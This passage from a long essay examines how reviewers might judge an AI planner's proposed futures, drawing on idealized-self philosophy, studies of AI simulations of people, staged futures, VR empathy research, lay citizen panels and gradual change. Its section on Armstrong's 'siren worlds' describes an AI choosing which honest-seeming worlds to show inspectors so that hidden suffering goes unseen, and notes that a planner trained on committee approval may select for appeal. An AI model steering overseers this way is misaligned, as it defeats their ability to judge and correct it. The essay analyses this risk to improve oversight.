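Someone therefore has to specify how idealized selves should learn and settle their internal conflicts. One option Carlsmith considers is to use the same rules for everybody, such as requiring an idealized self to know all the facts. But facts alone don't determine how much weight to give a simple principle when it clashes with a strong intuition. Another is to idealize each person as she now wishes to be. But many people have conflicting wishes about this, and a wish about how to reflect can be as mistaken as any other.

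The remaining possibility is to use whatever procedure the idealized self would choose, but that is circular unless we already know how to idealize her. Requiring her to approve of the procedure that produced her doesn't help much, because the paperclip enthusiast would also approve of the advertisement that produced him. Adding more checks leads to a similar problem. If ten copies of a person think about her values for a thousand years, she can still ask what a hundred copies would have concluded after a million years.

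This also affects the earlier calculation of errors. Everyone can agree that a delegate who misreads a forecast has made a mistake, but if she comes to value comfort more than self-government, that is a mistake only by some standard, which the chain was supposed to provide.

Horne, a philosopher who defends a version of idealizing, thinks the process produces too many selves. It removes some options, because most people would stop wanting to be a famous athlete if they understood the training and scrutiny. But it also adds options the person has never thought of, such as a fruit she would love or a hobby she would find absorbing. Horne imagines Greenie, who wants health, friendship and interesting work but cares especially about the environment. A fully informed Greenie might become a marine biologist on a remote island or an investor in green technology in Brussels. She might also become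 an eco-terrorist and find that life purposeful and full of close friendships.

Perhaps one idealized Greenie could appreciate all these lives equally, but then she couldn't tell the actual Greenie which to choose. If each life has its own idealized Greenie, the conservationist will find the terrorist horrifying, and the terrorist will despise her in return. Horne concludes that the actual Greenie is free to decide which of these selves to give authority to. This makes choosing an adviser part of choosing who to be, which is reasonable to ask of Greenie. It is harder to accept when a committee chooses an adviser for ten million people, since its choice may determine how all of them live.

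These objections would matter less if most ways of idealizing a person led to the same judgment. Carlsmith points out that hardly any plausible idealized version of him would want to spend its life eating bricks, so he can be confident that doing so would be a mistake even if those versions disagree about much else. Reviewers could check for similar agreement by asking the planner for a hundred chains that began with the same person but differed in what she read first, whom she met and how quickly she changed. If 97 of the final delegates rejected the example plan, the reviewers would have good reason for concern, but if 55 approved it and 45 didn't, they would learn mainly that the decision was still open.

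The percentage would depend on which chains the planner included, so reviewers would need to agree on a range of chains before seeing any results. The versions of a person could also agree because they all share a bias, in which case chains beginning with different people would be a better test. Yudkowsky already proposes looking for agreement across humanity, but his proposal gives an AI system little guidance where people's extrapolated wishes conflict, as they may well do about simulated lives and elections.

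Carlsmith ends up treating idealized selves as advisers, not authorities. A friend of his was distressed that his idealized self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answers that the friend could simply reject that self. This seems right, and it means that a reviewer who delegates the work of reflection is still responsible for the verdict. If the predicted delegate approves a plan, the reviewer still has to decide whether the delegate is someone she should listen to.

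### How well can AI imitate a particular person?

So far we have assumed that the planner's predictions about the delegates are accurate. Current AI systems can imitate a particular person's answers to some extent, but researchers have mostly tested them on opinions the person already holds.

In 2024 Joon Sung Park and colleagues used two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans to build a simulated version of each. A language model received the interview transcript and answered new questions in that person's place. On questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running study of American opinion, the simulations matched the real answers about 69% of the time. When asked again two weeks later, the people themselves repeated their answers about 81% of the time. The published result of 85% is the first figure divided by the second. The simulations predicted people's behavior less accurately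 in games about sharing money and trusting others with it.

In 2025 a team at Columbia University built similar simulations, called digital twins, of about 2,000 Americans from their answers to some 500 questions. On repeated questions, the twins' answers were about 72% accurate, compared with about 82% for the people themselves. The team then ran 19 further studies, many with material new to the twins. Average accuracy was about 75%, but simulations given only a person's basic demographic details did just as well. The correlation between a twin's answers and the matching person's was only about 0.2, and the twins did worse on political subjects than on social ones.

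Simulations of people can be highly accurate even when their answers correlate weakly with those of the people they simulate. If three quarters of people answer yes to a question, a simulation that always says yes will be right 75% of the time without using any information about the individual. Twelve digital twins could therefore impress a committee even if they were all copies of the same average citizen.

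Even a perfect match on surveys would not show that a twin could stand in for an idealized self, because the surveys record what people think now, and reviewers want to know what they would think after years of learning and arguing. Suppose a hundred people spend a month discussing the example plan, and twenty of them change their minds. If each twin just repeated its person's first answer, the twins would be right about eighty final opinions and wrong about the twenty that changed. Researchers would have to score the twins separately on those twenty, and check whether they predicted the reasons for the change as well as its direction.

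Such an experiment would be worth running, but a good result would support predictions about a month of reflection, not twenty years. Nobody has a record of what a person concluded after following a delegation chain to its end, so we have nothing to check a simulated last delegate against. A language model asked to play one might mostly reproduce opinions common in its training data, or whatever its developers had trained it to present as wise.

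## Does seeing or acting out a future improve judgment?

If no simulated judge can decide for the reviewers, they could try to become better judges themselves. A planner that can forecast an afternoon in year thirty of the example plan could also stage it, with actors or in virtual reality, and let the reviewers spend time there. Designers have done this on a small scale for about twenty years, under the name "experiential futures". They turn a written scenario into a place, an object or a performance that people can explore.

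### Four rooms in Honolulu

In late 2005 the Hawaii legislature asked a research centre at the University of Hawaii to help get residents discussing what the islands might be like in 2050. In his doctoral thesis, *The Futures of Everyday Life*, Candy (2010) explains that he and his colleagues at the centre knew many people find written scenarios dry. So in August 2006 they dressed four rooms in a former pineapple cannery as different futures, recruited two improv troupes, and sent in about 530 people. Each visitor spent half an hour in one future, discussed it in a small group, and then visited a second.

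In the first room, visitors questioned two candidates for governor, both of them corporations. In the second, they played refugees from sinking Pacific atolls, and soldiers in aloha-print uniforms made them swear loyalty to a puppet monarchy. In the third, they had been chosen by lottery for a compulsory course in subsistence skills, and they sat on the floor and learned about making clothes from hemp. The fourth room was a clinic for unmodified humans, who were lowering the Global Happiness Index average. Its staff offered them gills, wings or green skin that draws energy from sunlight, at public expense.

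The designers wanted visitors to find something good and something bad in every room. They based the third on a kind of future that had long been popular with Hawaii's residents, and included the compulsory course to remind them of its drawbacks. Staging can help reviewers notice such drawbacks, because it is easy to approve of a society that lives within its means without considering who has to attend the classes. According to Candy's retrospective *Ghosts of futures past* (2016), one man in the second room was so disturbed by the cynical use of Hawaiian culture that he interrupted the actors to argue. He might have objected less strongly to a written summary.

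The organisers' exit survey, which 287 people answered, included one question about the rooms. It asked whether the experience was thought-provoking and motivated them to act, and 60% agreed strongly and 34% somewhat. Candy regrets that the question combined two different things. The 94% total is also less impressive because the same share agreed that the speeches and presentations had given them new information, though only 55% agreed strongly. The survey didn't ask whether anyone understood a future better, and there was no comparison group that had only read the scenarios. Ten years later, Candy called the immediate political results underwhelming, for reasons that went well beyond the rooms.

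### Meeting an older self

In the first study of Hershfield, Goldstein and colleagues' *Increasing Saving Behavior Through Age-Progressed Renderings of the Future Self* (2011), students wearing virtual-reality headsets looked into a virtual mirror and saw either their present face or a version that software had aged to about seventy, which moved as they moved. They then divided an imaginary $1,000 among a retirement fund, a checking account, a gift and a party. Those who saw the older face put an average of $172 into the fund, compared with $80 for the others. In three further studies, people who saw their older selves were also more willing to wait for money.

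The students learned nothing about being seventy except roughly what they would look like. Hershfield and colleagues propose that saving feels like giving money to a stranger when people feel little connection to their future selves, and that the mirror strengthens this connection. In Pettigrew's terms, the mirror seems to give the later self more weight without improving the estimate of how that self will rate anything. This may well be useful, since many Americans save too little, but the mirror would presumably also lead someone who already saved too much to save even more. To show that it improved people's judgment, researchers would have to find that it moved each person's saving closer to what she would need.

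Seeing an aged image of oneself can also weaken the sense of connection to one's future self. Yeung and Chung (2025), in *Emotional reactions to the aged future self matter*, randomly assigned 203 workers in Hong Kong (average age 41) to see either a current or an aged photograph of themselves. The aged photographs made participants feel more negatively about their future selves, and therefore less close to them.

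*Future You* (Pataranutaporn, Winson and colleagues, 2024) let people talk to a simulation of their older self. Participants aged 18 to 30 described their lives so far and what they hoped to have at sixty. A language model turned these answers into memories for the older self, and software aged the participant's photograph. They then exchanged messages with the simulation for ten to thirty minutes. The comparison groups talked to an ordinary chatbot, answered the same questions about their lives without the conversation, or did neither. All 344 participants rated themselves on seven-point scales before and after.

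| Group | People | Change in anxiety | Change in connection to future self |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older self | 73 | −0.68 | +0.42 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 103 | −0.12 | +0.06 |
| Questions only | 76 | −0.04 | +0.22 |
| Neither | 92 | +0.21 | 0.00 |

The difference in anxiety between the first two groups narrowly missed statistical significance. The conversation had no detectable effect on optimism, insight or how much people considered the future consequences of their actions.

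The older self's life came from the user's own hopes. In one example, someone who wanted to teach biology in Boston would meet a retired biology teacher who remembered helping a struggling student pass. The model's instructions also described the user as successful. Such a pleasant story may partly explain why people felt less anxious, but it gave them no new evidence that the life they hoped for would suit them. Pataranutaporn and colleagues warn that an inaccurate picture of the future could influence people's behavior in harmful ways.

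An accurate planner could provide a better informed character. A reviewer who questioned her predicted self from year thirty would learn things she could not have invented, such as what that self did last Tuesday and what she found boring. But this would be hindsight evaluation by interview, and the character might be as content as the man who came to love paperclips. The reviewer might also give the character's opinion more weight after a friendly conversation with someone who has her own face than she would if she read it in a transcript.

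### Living as somebody else

Staging can also show a reviewer the life of a person unlike her. *Building long-term empathy* (Herrera, Bailenson and colleagues, 2018) compared two ways of imagining homelessness. Some people read a narrative and imagined themselves in it, while others lost their home in virtual reality, starting with an eviction notice. The first study followed 117 people for eight weeks. Both groups reported similar empathy for homeless people, but the virtual-reality group had more positive and longer-lasting attitudes towards them, and more people in that group signed a petition supporting them.

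The second study added a version on an ordinary computer screen and a group that received only facts. Again, the three groups that took a homeless person's perspective reported similar levels of empathy. But Inverse reported that 85% of the virtual-reality group signed a petition for affordable housing, compared with 66% of those who used the screen. The higher rate doesn't show that the virtual-reality group understood homelessness better, though signing may be the right response to it. A committee that experienced the outcomes of plans in virtual reality before voting might also approve more plans without having learned more about them.

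The effect may also be narrow. *Virtual reality perspective-taking increases cognitive empathy for specific others* (van Loon, Bailenson and colleagues, 2018) reports a preregistered experiment with 180 participants, in which people lived through a simulated day as another student and then played economic games with a partner. They became more inclined to consider the partner's point of view only if the partner was the student whose day they had lived. So a reviewer who spent a simulated day as a contented musician under the example plan might give no more thought than before to the musician's neighbour, who misses voting.

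Some simulations have left people with worse beliefs. Herrera and colleagues describe a study in which people listened to intrusive sounds for fifteen minutes to simulate schizophrenia, and their attitudes towards people with the condition worsened. In another study, covering participants' eyes to simulate blindness made them more concerned for blind people but also spread misinformation and reinforced stereotypes. One likely reason is that a blindfold shows what the first few minutes of blindness are like, while a blind person has had years to learn how to cook and cross the road. The healthy people who overestimated the misery of dialysis probably made a similar mistake without a simulation. Half an hour in the example plan's simulated environments would also show a reviewer only what a newcomer experiences, and could mislead them about year thirty even if every detail were correct.

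### Speaking for a future generation

In Future Design, a method developed by the Japanese economist Tatsuya Saijo and colleagues, some participants in a discussion act as members of a future generation and argue for its interests. The method needs no equipment. In a laboratory version published in 2017, groups of three could either take more money at the expense of later groups or take less and leave later groups no worse off. Only 28% of ordinary groups took less, compared with 60% of groups in which one member was assigned to speak for the later groups.

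The town of Yahaba in northern Japan used the method to plan for 2060. Some groups of residents discussed the town as themselves, and others as people living there in 2060. The first groups concentrated on present problems, while the second gave more priority to ambitious long-term projects.

In the laboratory, everyone knew that the later groups wanted money, so the person speaking for them brought no new information and mainly made their interests harder to ignore. The residents of Yahaba had to guess what people in 2060 would want, and probably guessed that they would want much the same things as people today. Someone speaking for citizens in year thirty of the example plan might demand elections that those citizens don't miss. The planner could correct her by forecasting what they would say. She would then represent them well, but the reviewers would still have to decide how much their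 wishes should count.

### Testing for accuracy

These experiments measured savings, feelings, petitions and choices in games, so they show that staging a future can change what people do and feel. To test whether it improves judgment, researchers need something to check the judgment against, such as the patients' own moods recorded in the dialysis study. They could have one group of healthy people read about a week on dialysis and another live through a simulated one, then see whose predictions came closer to the patients' reports. For the example plan, reviewers could guess how its inhabitants would rate a typical day, before and after a visit, and compare both guesses with the planner's forecast.

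A good result would show only that the visit helped reviewers predict feelings. They would still have to judge whether a world with those feelings was worth choosing. A visit could help by giving them reasons they hadn't thought of, such as the objection that the man in the second Honolulu room raised. Those reasons would have to remain convincing after a discussion with people who had not made the visit.

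Vividly imagining an outcome can bias people's judgment of it. In 1985 Steven Sherman, Robert Cialdini and colleagues told students about an invented disease. Students who imagined having it with familiar symptoms, such as headaches and aching muscles, thought they were more likely to catch it than students who had only read the description. Those who tried to imagine vague symptoms, such as an inflamed liver, thought they were less likely to. In an earlier experiment, Cialdini and two colleagues asked some homeowners in Arizona to imagine using cable television, then a novelty, and gave others only information about it. About 47% of the first group later subscribed, compared with about 20% of the second.

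Even if a reviewer takes her probabilities from the planner instead of relying on how likely an event feels, she will probably find it hard to give equal weight to two equally likely versions of year thirty when she has walked around only one of them. Candy accepts that a staged scenario has to specify many more details than a written one, and presents the use of several contrasting rooms partly as protection against being misled by those details. A committee could protect itself in a similar way by staging the present alongside the plan, and by choosing at random which citizens and hours to stage, so that it also sees uneventful parts of people's lives.

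AI systems are making it easier to stage futures in this way. Genie 3, which Google DeepMind announced in August 2025, turns a written description into a scene that a user can move around in, and at its release it could keep the scene consistent for a few minutes. Reviewers would learn little about a plan from a scene that merely looks plausible, so the planner's forecast would have to determine what the scene contains. But easier staging would also let reviewers tour thousands of futures and pick the one they liked best.

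### Siren worlds

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher in AI safety, argues in *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* (2014) that judging future worlds by inspecting them would be dangerous. He imagines an evil AI system that designs worlds for people to inspect. It has to be honest, but it can choose which worlds to show them. It would therefore design a siren world, one that seems irresistible but hides terrible suffering where the inspectors will never look. Armstrong suspects that he would fall for a world that looked wrong and frightening at first, but gradually seemed to teach him what he had valued all along.

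He then removes the evil designer from the argument. If such worlds are possible, anyone who searches through enough possible worlds will eventually find one. He also describes "marketing worlds", which hide no deliberate evil but seem better than any good world could. Puppets could spend all their time displaying happiness to an unseen observer, which really happy people don't do. More inspection doesn't remove the problem, because a search for the world that does best under inspection will favor worlds that can also pass the additional checks.

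Suppose one possible world in 10¹⁰⁰ is acceptable and one in 10¹²⁰ is a siren world. Reviewers look at randomly selected worlds and choose the one that appeals to them most. They always prefer a siren world to an acceptable one, and an acceptable one to any other.

| Worlds searched | Acceptable worlds expected | Siren worlds expected | Likely choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁹⁸ | 0.01 | 10⁻²² | Neither kind |
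| 10¹⁰⁵ | 100,000 | 10⁻¹⁵ | Acceptable |
| 10¹²⁵ | 10²⁵ | 100,000 | Siren |

The longest search finds far more acceptable worlds than the others but still ends in disaster. One remedy is to take the first world that meets a fixed standard, which leaves about a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of choosing a siren world. A reader suggested this remedy, and Armstrong prefers it to his own first version. He also suggests considering only the worlds that could result from a few real decisions. Twenty-five yes-or-no decisions lead to about 33 million worlds, probably too few to include a siren world unless one of the decisions involves switching on an AI system designed to pass inspection.

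Several readers were unconvinced. One asked how anybody could search through whole universes. Armstrong replied that people might face the same problem if an AI system simulated the consequences of a choice and they glanced at the result before approving it, which is close to the reviewers' position. Another reader argued that good things tend to come together. Engineers who want a fast and efficient car will make it aerodynamic even if nobody asks them to, and a society with excellent education and equality between the sexes will probably have few unwanted pregnancies. Armstrong answered that a world with a lot of one good may often have a lot of another, but the world with the most of the first need not have much of the second. For instance, the abortion rate is lowest in a world where nobody conceives.

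A third objection was that the most attractive world needn't be worse than other worlds that look acceptable. If attractiveness and quality were unrelated among those worlds, the most attractive one would on average be as good as one picked at random. The objection is correct, so the argument depends on attractiveness and quality conflicting. Armstrong expects them to conflict wherever controlling people makes them look happier or freer than leaving them alone would. That seems plausible for a world under the complete control of an AI system, but less so for a modest reform that leaves people free to complain.

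The most important objection for reviewers is that siren worlds may not be rare. Many possible futures contain an AI system whose designers almost succeeded in giving it good aims, and these could look very much like good futures. If such futures turned up once in 10⁹⁹ worlds and acceptable ones once in 10¹⁰⁰, the first world to pass inspection would be a siren world ten times out of eleven.

An honest forecast helps against hidden suffering, since reviewers can ask whether anyone is suffering and get a true answer. It offers less protection against a marketing world, where every answer may be true and attractive. Reviewers should therefore also ask how the planner came to propose this plan. If its developers trained it on how often committees approved its plans, it has already searched for plans that appeal to committees, and even the first plan it shows them may have been selected through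 a very long search.

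## Can lay panels judge unfamiliar technologies?

Reviewers can be ordinary citizens as well as officials or experts. The Danish government set up the Danish Board of Technology to assess new technologies. From 1987, the board asked small groups of citizens to judge developments such as gene therapy and electronic surveillance, often before most people had any experience of them. Researchers call this participatory technology assessment. A government could ask a similar panel to judge the example plan.

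### The Danish consensus conference

The Danish Board of Technology's *Consensus Conference* describes how the board recruits and prepares a lay panel. The board writes to about 1,000 randomly chosen adults. From those who want to take part, it picks fourteen who differ as much as possible in age, sex, education, occupation and home region. The panel members read about the subject and spend two weekends deciding which questions to ask and helping to choose the experts who will answer them.

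A three-day public conference follows. On the first day, twelve to fifteen experts answer the panel's questions. The next morning the panel and the audience question them further, and then the panel withdraws to write its verdict, working late into the evening to find wording that everyone can accept. On the third day it presents the verdict. The experts may correct factual errors but may not change the panel's opinions. The board then sends the verdict and the experts' papers to members of parliament.

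In November 1992, a Danish lay panel considered genetic engineering in animals. According to the Context Institute, the panel decided that engineering new pets would be "entirely unacceptable" but that using the same methods to develop a cancer treatment would be ethical, and its conclusions influenced later legislation. It is hard to say how much, since parliament also heard from other people. Two earlier conferences had clearer results. After the first, in 1987, parliament decided not to fund gene technology on animals in a research programme. After a 1989 conference on irradiating food to preserve it, parliament opposed the practice for everything except dry spices, and Denmark kept to that policy.

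*Consensus conferences and technological animals* (Klüver, 1998) claims that lay people do as good a job as an ethicist could and have far more political credibility. Klüver worked for the board, so he was not neutral, but the 1992 verdict is sensible. The panel was weighing the purposes of the technology, and everyone has some idea of how much a cancer treatment matters compared with a novel pet, so it didn't need to know what owning an engineered pet is like. But in the example plan, many of the purposes are unfamiliar, not just the technology.

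Later events can't easily show whether such a verdict was right. Since 2003, American shops have sold aquarium fish engineered to glow. People who think the fish are harmless will conclude that the panel was too strict, while people who object to using animals as ornaments will conclude that it saw the problem early. Denmark's long refusal to irradiate food doesn't settle the matter either, since a policy can last simply because nobody reopens it.

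A panel also depends on what its experts choose to mention. At the 1995 conference on gene therapy, experts told the panel that medical treatments could not be patented, which was the practice in Denmark. A panel that assumed this was true everywhere would have had little reason to ask who might own the treatments in other countries.

### Judging altered people

In March 2008 American universities adapted the Danish method to a subject much closer to the example plan. *National Citizens' Technology Forum* (Hamlett, Cobb and Guston, 2008) describes how 74 people at six sites considered technologies that might enhance human abilities. They read a briefing of about sixty pages, met for a weekend, talked online with experts and the other sites in nine two-hour sessions, and met for a second weekend to write recommendations. Each site wrote its own report by consensus, and each participant received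 $500.

Participants also filled in questionnaires before and after. *Creating informed public opinion* (Cobb, 2011) reports their views on five imagined technologies. Participants not counted in either figure of a pair took neither side.

| Technology | Support, before → after | Oppose, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Implants that send information from one brain to another | 31% → 11% | 30% → 51% |
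| Devices that send information to the brain during sleep | 37% → 26% | 27% → 40% |
| Drugs that stop prisoners escaping | 34% → 26% | 41% → 51% |
| Bionic eyes that magnify and zoom | 32% → 29% | 14% → 36% |
| Implants that detect disease early | 89% → 89% | 1% → 3% |

Participants turned against every application except the one that was plainly medical. But the share who thought the benefits of enhancement in general would exceed the risks doubled, from 23% to 46%. The share who thought the opposite rose from 6% to 28%, and the share with no opinion fell from 55% to 3%. People can evidently warm to a technology in general while rejecting most of the examples. If reviewers asked a panel only whether the example plan was good overall, they might get a much more favorable answer than if they asked about an ordinary day under it.

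The briefing may have caused some of the opposition. One of its fictional scenes described a brain chip whose owner would wake up knowing whatever the chip had received overnight. The chip made sleep impossible without a magnetic cage locked to the head and upper neck, and new owners had to attend nine months of classes. Scientists had checked that the scenes were technically plausible, but such a chip wouldn't necessarily need a cage. Participants who rejected learning in their sleep may have objected mainly to the cage. An accurate planner would describe the device people would really use, but someone would still have to decide which of its features to present first.

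Participants' average score on six factual questions rose from 3.97 to 5.27. Cobb also used a stricter scale, from −6 to 12, which rewarded confident correct answers, gave no points for lucky guesses and deducted points for confident mistakes. On that scale the average rose from 3.72 to 8.96. But neither score explained participants' opinions about enhancement or whether those opinions changed. Cobb's most likely explanation is that the questions had little bearing on the opinions. For example, one question asked what nanoscience is, and learning the answer gives a person no more reason to want a bionic eye.

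Critics of group discussion, notably the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, fear that members drift towards whatever the majority thought at the start, because they hear more arguments on that side. Cobb looked for this drift in views about risks and benefits, and found that only one of the six sites moved further in its original direction, while opinions became more varied at five. Four sites did move further in their original direction on how hopeful people felt, but only slightly. Cobb warns that participants may have avoided the drift because few of them held strong views about enhancement beforehand. Members of a panel judging the example plan would already have strong views about elections and death, so they might be more prone to it.

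The forum had no control group, so reading the briefing alone might have changed opinions just as much. The participants were also not representative of Americans. About 31% had been to graduate school, compared with 9% nationally, and only 9% were Republicans, compared with 27% nationally.

### Who speaks for the public?

Even a perfectly random panel may differ from the country by chance. Suppose 60% of a country would favour the example plan if everyone could prepare as thoroughly as the panel. A random panel of fourteen would have a majority in favour about 69% of the time, an even split 16% of the time and a majority against 15% of the time. Running several panels, as the Americans did, makes unrepresentative results easier to spot.

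In 2003 the British government sponsored GM Nation?, a six-week public debate on whether to allow commercial growing of genetically modified crops. The debate's official evaluators, Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues, report in *Difficulties in evaluating public engagement initiatives* (2005) that some 20,000 people attended open meetings and that the organisers received 36,553 completed questionnaires. Since anyone could attend, the organisers also recruited 77 people to reflect a cross-section of the population. These people met in ten small groups, spent two weeks reading about the subject and keeping diaries, and then met again.

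The organisers used the small groups to argue that the wider public's values were not completely different from those of the activists at the open meetings. According to Open University teaching material, two critics, Campbell and Townsend, questioned this. The organisers then played down the claim and stressed that the groups showed how people's views developed over the two weeks. A survey of the public, commissioned by the evaluators just after the debate, found that 36% opposed GM food, according to FoodNavigator's *British opposition to GM over-estimated, claims report* (2004). Rowe and colleagues concluded that participants in the debate were more negative than the public.

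The two sides were partly arguing about different opinions, because a survey records what people think before they study a subject and the small groups were meant to show what they think afterwards. If ordinary people moved towards the activists' views as they read, the activists could be unrepresentative of the public and still be a fair guide to what it would think after studying the subject. But the groups are weak evidence of such a shift, since they included only 77 people, who read whatever they could find during a public quarrel.

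The government had promised to take lay views into account, but Rowe and colleagues found that the debate had little influence on the policy that followed. The American forum had no formal link to policy, and its participants left feeling better able to understand political issues but slightly less able to affect them. If a government approved the example plan after consulting a panel with no power to stop it, the panel might mainly make the decision look more democratic than it was.

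### Deliberation with machines

Consensus conferences are slow and expensive, and AI systems could let far more people take part. In *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested a system called the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a political question. A language model drafts several statements that might express the group's shared view, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The system counts the predicted rankings as votes and shows the group the winning statement. Members then criticise the statement, and the system revises it.

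The experiments involved 5,734 people in Britain. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points, but people who only read one another's opinions did not move closer together. Another trial, with 200 people chosen to resemble the British population, also brought opinions closer. The system used a language model from 2022, so current models could probably write better statements.

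But the questions were about familiar British policy, and the participants heard no experts. The machine also picks the statement it predicts people will endorse. That is reasonable for a mediator, but people can endorse the same statement for different reasons, especially if it is vague. If participants discussing the example plan had no settled preference about it, a well-drafted statement might give them one, and a planner that also drafted the statements would be writing the judgment of its own plan.

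Other projects have asked the public about AI itself. In a deliberative poll, a large representative sample answers a questionnaire, discusses the subject in small groups, questions experts and then answers the questionnaire again. Participants don't have to agree. Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran one with Meta in 2023, with 1,545 participants from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Majorities accepted chatbots that behave like people as long as users know what they are talking to. In 2025 the lab and several companies ran another poll in the United States and India about AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks for a user. Participants in such a poll can try a chatbot before they judge it, but no panel could experience year thirty of a plan before judging the plan.

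### The Collingridge dilemma

Organisers ask panels about technologies while hardly anyone has used them, because waiting makes the technologies harder to control. The British scholar David Collingridge described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in 1980. Genus and Stirling explain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that people can easily control a technology when it is new, but they don't yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are obvious, control has become slow and expensive. In 1900 a city could have planned for fewer cars at little cost, but few people would have seen a reason to. By 1960 the change would have been much harder, because many residents had bought houses they could reach only by car.

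*Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) identifies three assumptions behind the dilemma, which concern timing, knowledge and power. Even an accurate planner could leave reviewers without the knowledge Collingridge was writing about, which is knowledge of harms. Its forecast could tell them about the traffic before anyone built a road, and even list every consequence of the example plan, without settling which consequences are harmful. Reviewers might find that out only by living under the plan, when reversing it would be difficult. They would also be in a worse position than the residents of 1960, who could still hate the traffic, because people in year thirty may no longer mind what today's reviewers would have wanted to prevent.

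Collingridge recommended technologies whose mistakes people can correct, rather than concluding that control was hopeless. He also wanted societies to keep several options available so that they would not depend on one. In electricity supply, for example, many small generators would make it easier to change plans than a few very large ones.

### Who decides, who gains and who can leave

The American panels asked for much the same kind of protection. All six wanted effective regulation and better public information. Five wanted fair access to enhancements, and five wanted research on treating disease to come first. Three wanted people to keep the right to refuse. None of the recommendations that Hamlett and colleagues list concerns whether a life with a brain chip would be good.

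The consensus rule, which required everyone to accept a report, probably explains some of this. After the forum, 51% of participants opposed implants that connect brains and 11% supported them, so they could hardly agree on whether such implants were desirable. But people on both sides could support a demand for a strong regulator. The reports therefore leave out judgments that participants were willing to make in private.

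The questions the panels did answer are still good ones. Most adults have dealt with an official or landlord they could not challenge, so they can judge whether a citizen under the example plan has any real way to contest the house she receives. They can also ask whether some families wait longer than others, and whether a person who leaves the simulated environments can still find work and company outside. A bad answer would be reason enough to reject the plan, just as a forecast of more child deaths would be.

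Good answers to questions about safeguards would not be enough to approve the plan. It could treat everyone fairly, force nobody to take part and still replace most of what people now care about with things that turn out to be trivial. The question of who decides is also not only about safeguards, because a panel that rejects the plan because it would abolish elections is already judging the outcome.

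According to the Danish Board of Technology's *Consensus Conference on Gene Therapy*, the board organised its 1995 conference partly to consider the harder question of how people's view of themselves and of disease would change as doctors made more and more repairs to the body. A panel reviewing the example plan could address both kinds of question by writing a shared set of conditions and then voting privately on whether its members would want the outcome if the planner met every condition. If all fourteen members signed the conditions but split seven to seven on the outcome, a government would learn much more than it would from a unanimous report.

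## Does gradual change let values keep pace?

A lay panel asked to judge year thirty of the example plan would recognise very little in that world. Year one would be much easier to judge. If a government carried out the plan gradually, and each year's citizens decided whether to continue, nobody would ever have to judge more than the next step.

### One year at a time

In an online discussion of the report on the diamond vault, one commenter, apparently Paul Christiano, described a version of this idea. He wrote that he might not be able to tell whether things were going well for a person in 2030, and he didn't want to take that person's word for it. He would rather ask someone in 2029 whether 2030 looked good, after relying on someone in 2028 to judge 2029 in the same way. He found the process a bit scary but no worse than the way people already run their lives.

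Gradual change is the delegation chain with longer steps, and it carries the same risk of compounding errors. But a society can live through each step instead of relying on a planner to predict them all. By year nine of the example plan, a citizen has spent years visiting the simulated environments and knows several healthy hundred-year-olds. If someone proposes moving her workplace into the environments in year ten, she can imagine the result fairly well, because it resembles what she already does on Saturdays. L. A. Paul's argument has little force here, since the step would teach her little that she doesn't already know. The new arrangement also hasn't yet shaped her opinion of it, though the previous nine years have.

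A commenter on Carlsmith's essay about idealized selves, apparently Christiano again, gave similar advice. Many possible idealized selves would approve of the process that produced them, so he suggested moving in "little baby steps", with the person at each step approving the next. He thought this would work best at the start, while people were fixing urgent and obvious problems, and would soon leave them with the hard questions. He also warned that early steps can change the balance between a person's conflicting desires and, in groups, often change the balance of power. If the example plan began by closing the local housing offices, it would scatter the people most likely to defend elected councils five years later.

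### Aspiring and drifting

Small steps would be most useful if people could work towards values they don't yet understand. Agnes Callard argues that they can, through a process she calls aspiration, as when someone comes to love music she once found dull. *The Problem of Self-Creation* (Callard, 2018) takes up a paradox adapted from Galen Strawson. If a new value follows from the values a person already has, she hasn't really changed, but if it doesn't, the change seems not to be her own doing. Callard answers that an aspirant is guided by the person she is trying to become. She measures her progress against that later self, whom she understands better as she goes along.

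Becoming a parent can be gradual in the same way. As Thomason explains in *Aspiration*, a review of Callard's book, people considering it imagine being parents and watch or play with children to see what it would be like. Their decision to go ahead is one point in a longer process.

But Callard's aspirant is trying to change. In *Proleptic Reasons* (2016), Callard describes her as aware that she doesn't fully appreciate something and feeling the need to improve. Another review, *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, objects that Callard's aspirants have no desire to do what they are pursuing, only an intellectual respect for it. Most citizens under the example plan would probably be the reverse, spending another evening in the simulated environments because their friends were there and they enjoyed it, without any thought of learning a new value.

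In *Opting*, the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit describes drifting, in which a person makes only small decisions and sees afterwards that together they determined the course of her life. She contrasts this with opting, which is knowingly making a decision that will transform one's beliefs and desires and can't practically be undone. She cites the psychologists Irving Janis and Leon Mann, who observed that people sometimes drift into a marriage or career. They also report a study in which lawbreakers had often drifted into criminal careers without ever deciding to pursue them.

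She also recommends small steps, as long as people take them deliberately. A scholar who is offered a professorship in a country she has never visited might teach there for a term and later bring her family for a year. Accepting may then no longer feel like a big decision. Unlike a drifter, she knows where the steps are leading, and she can go home after each one. In a yearly vote on the example plan, citizens would therefore need to see the whole thirty-year forecast and be able to undo the previous step as well as refuse the next.

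Ullmann-Margalit adds that someone who has opted keeps comparing her life with the one she turned down. A drifter can't easily do this, because she never turned anything down. A society that approved thirty small changes might likewise never have considered whether to give up its old way of life.

### Thirty approvals

Suppose the example plan moves society one unit a year away from how people live today, and each year's citizens approve that year's change. The first year's citizens would accept no more than five units in total, yet society passes that limit in year six and reaches six times that limit by year thirty.

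A slightly richer model shows what those approvals depend on. Suppose people refuse to continue once the world is more than five units from their sense of normal. Each year the world moves *s* units, and then their sense of normal moves a fraction *k* of the way towards it. The gap starts at *s* and grows towards *s* ÷ *k*.

| Units of change per year (*s*) | Share of the gap that people close each year (*k*) | Gap approached | What happens |
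|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 4 | They approve every year |
| 2 | 25% | 8 | They refuse in year 4 |
| 1 | 10% | 10 | They refuse in year 7 |
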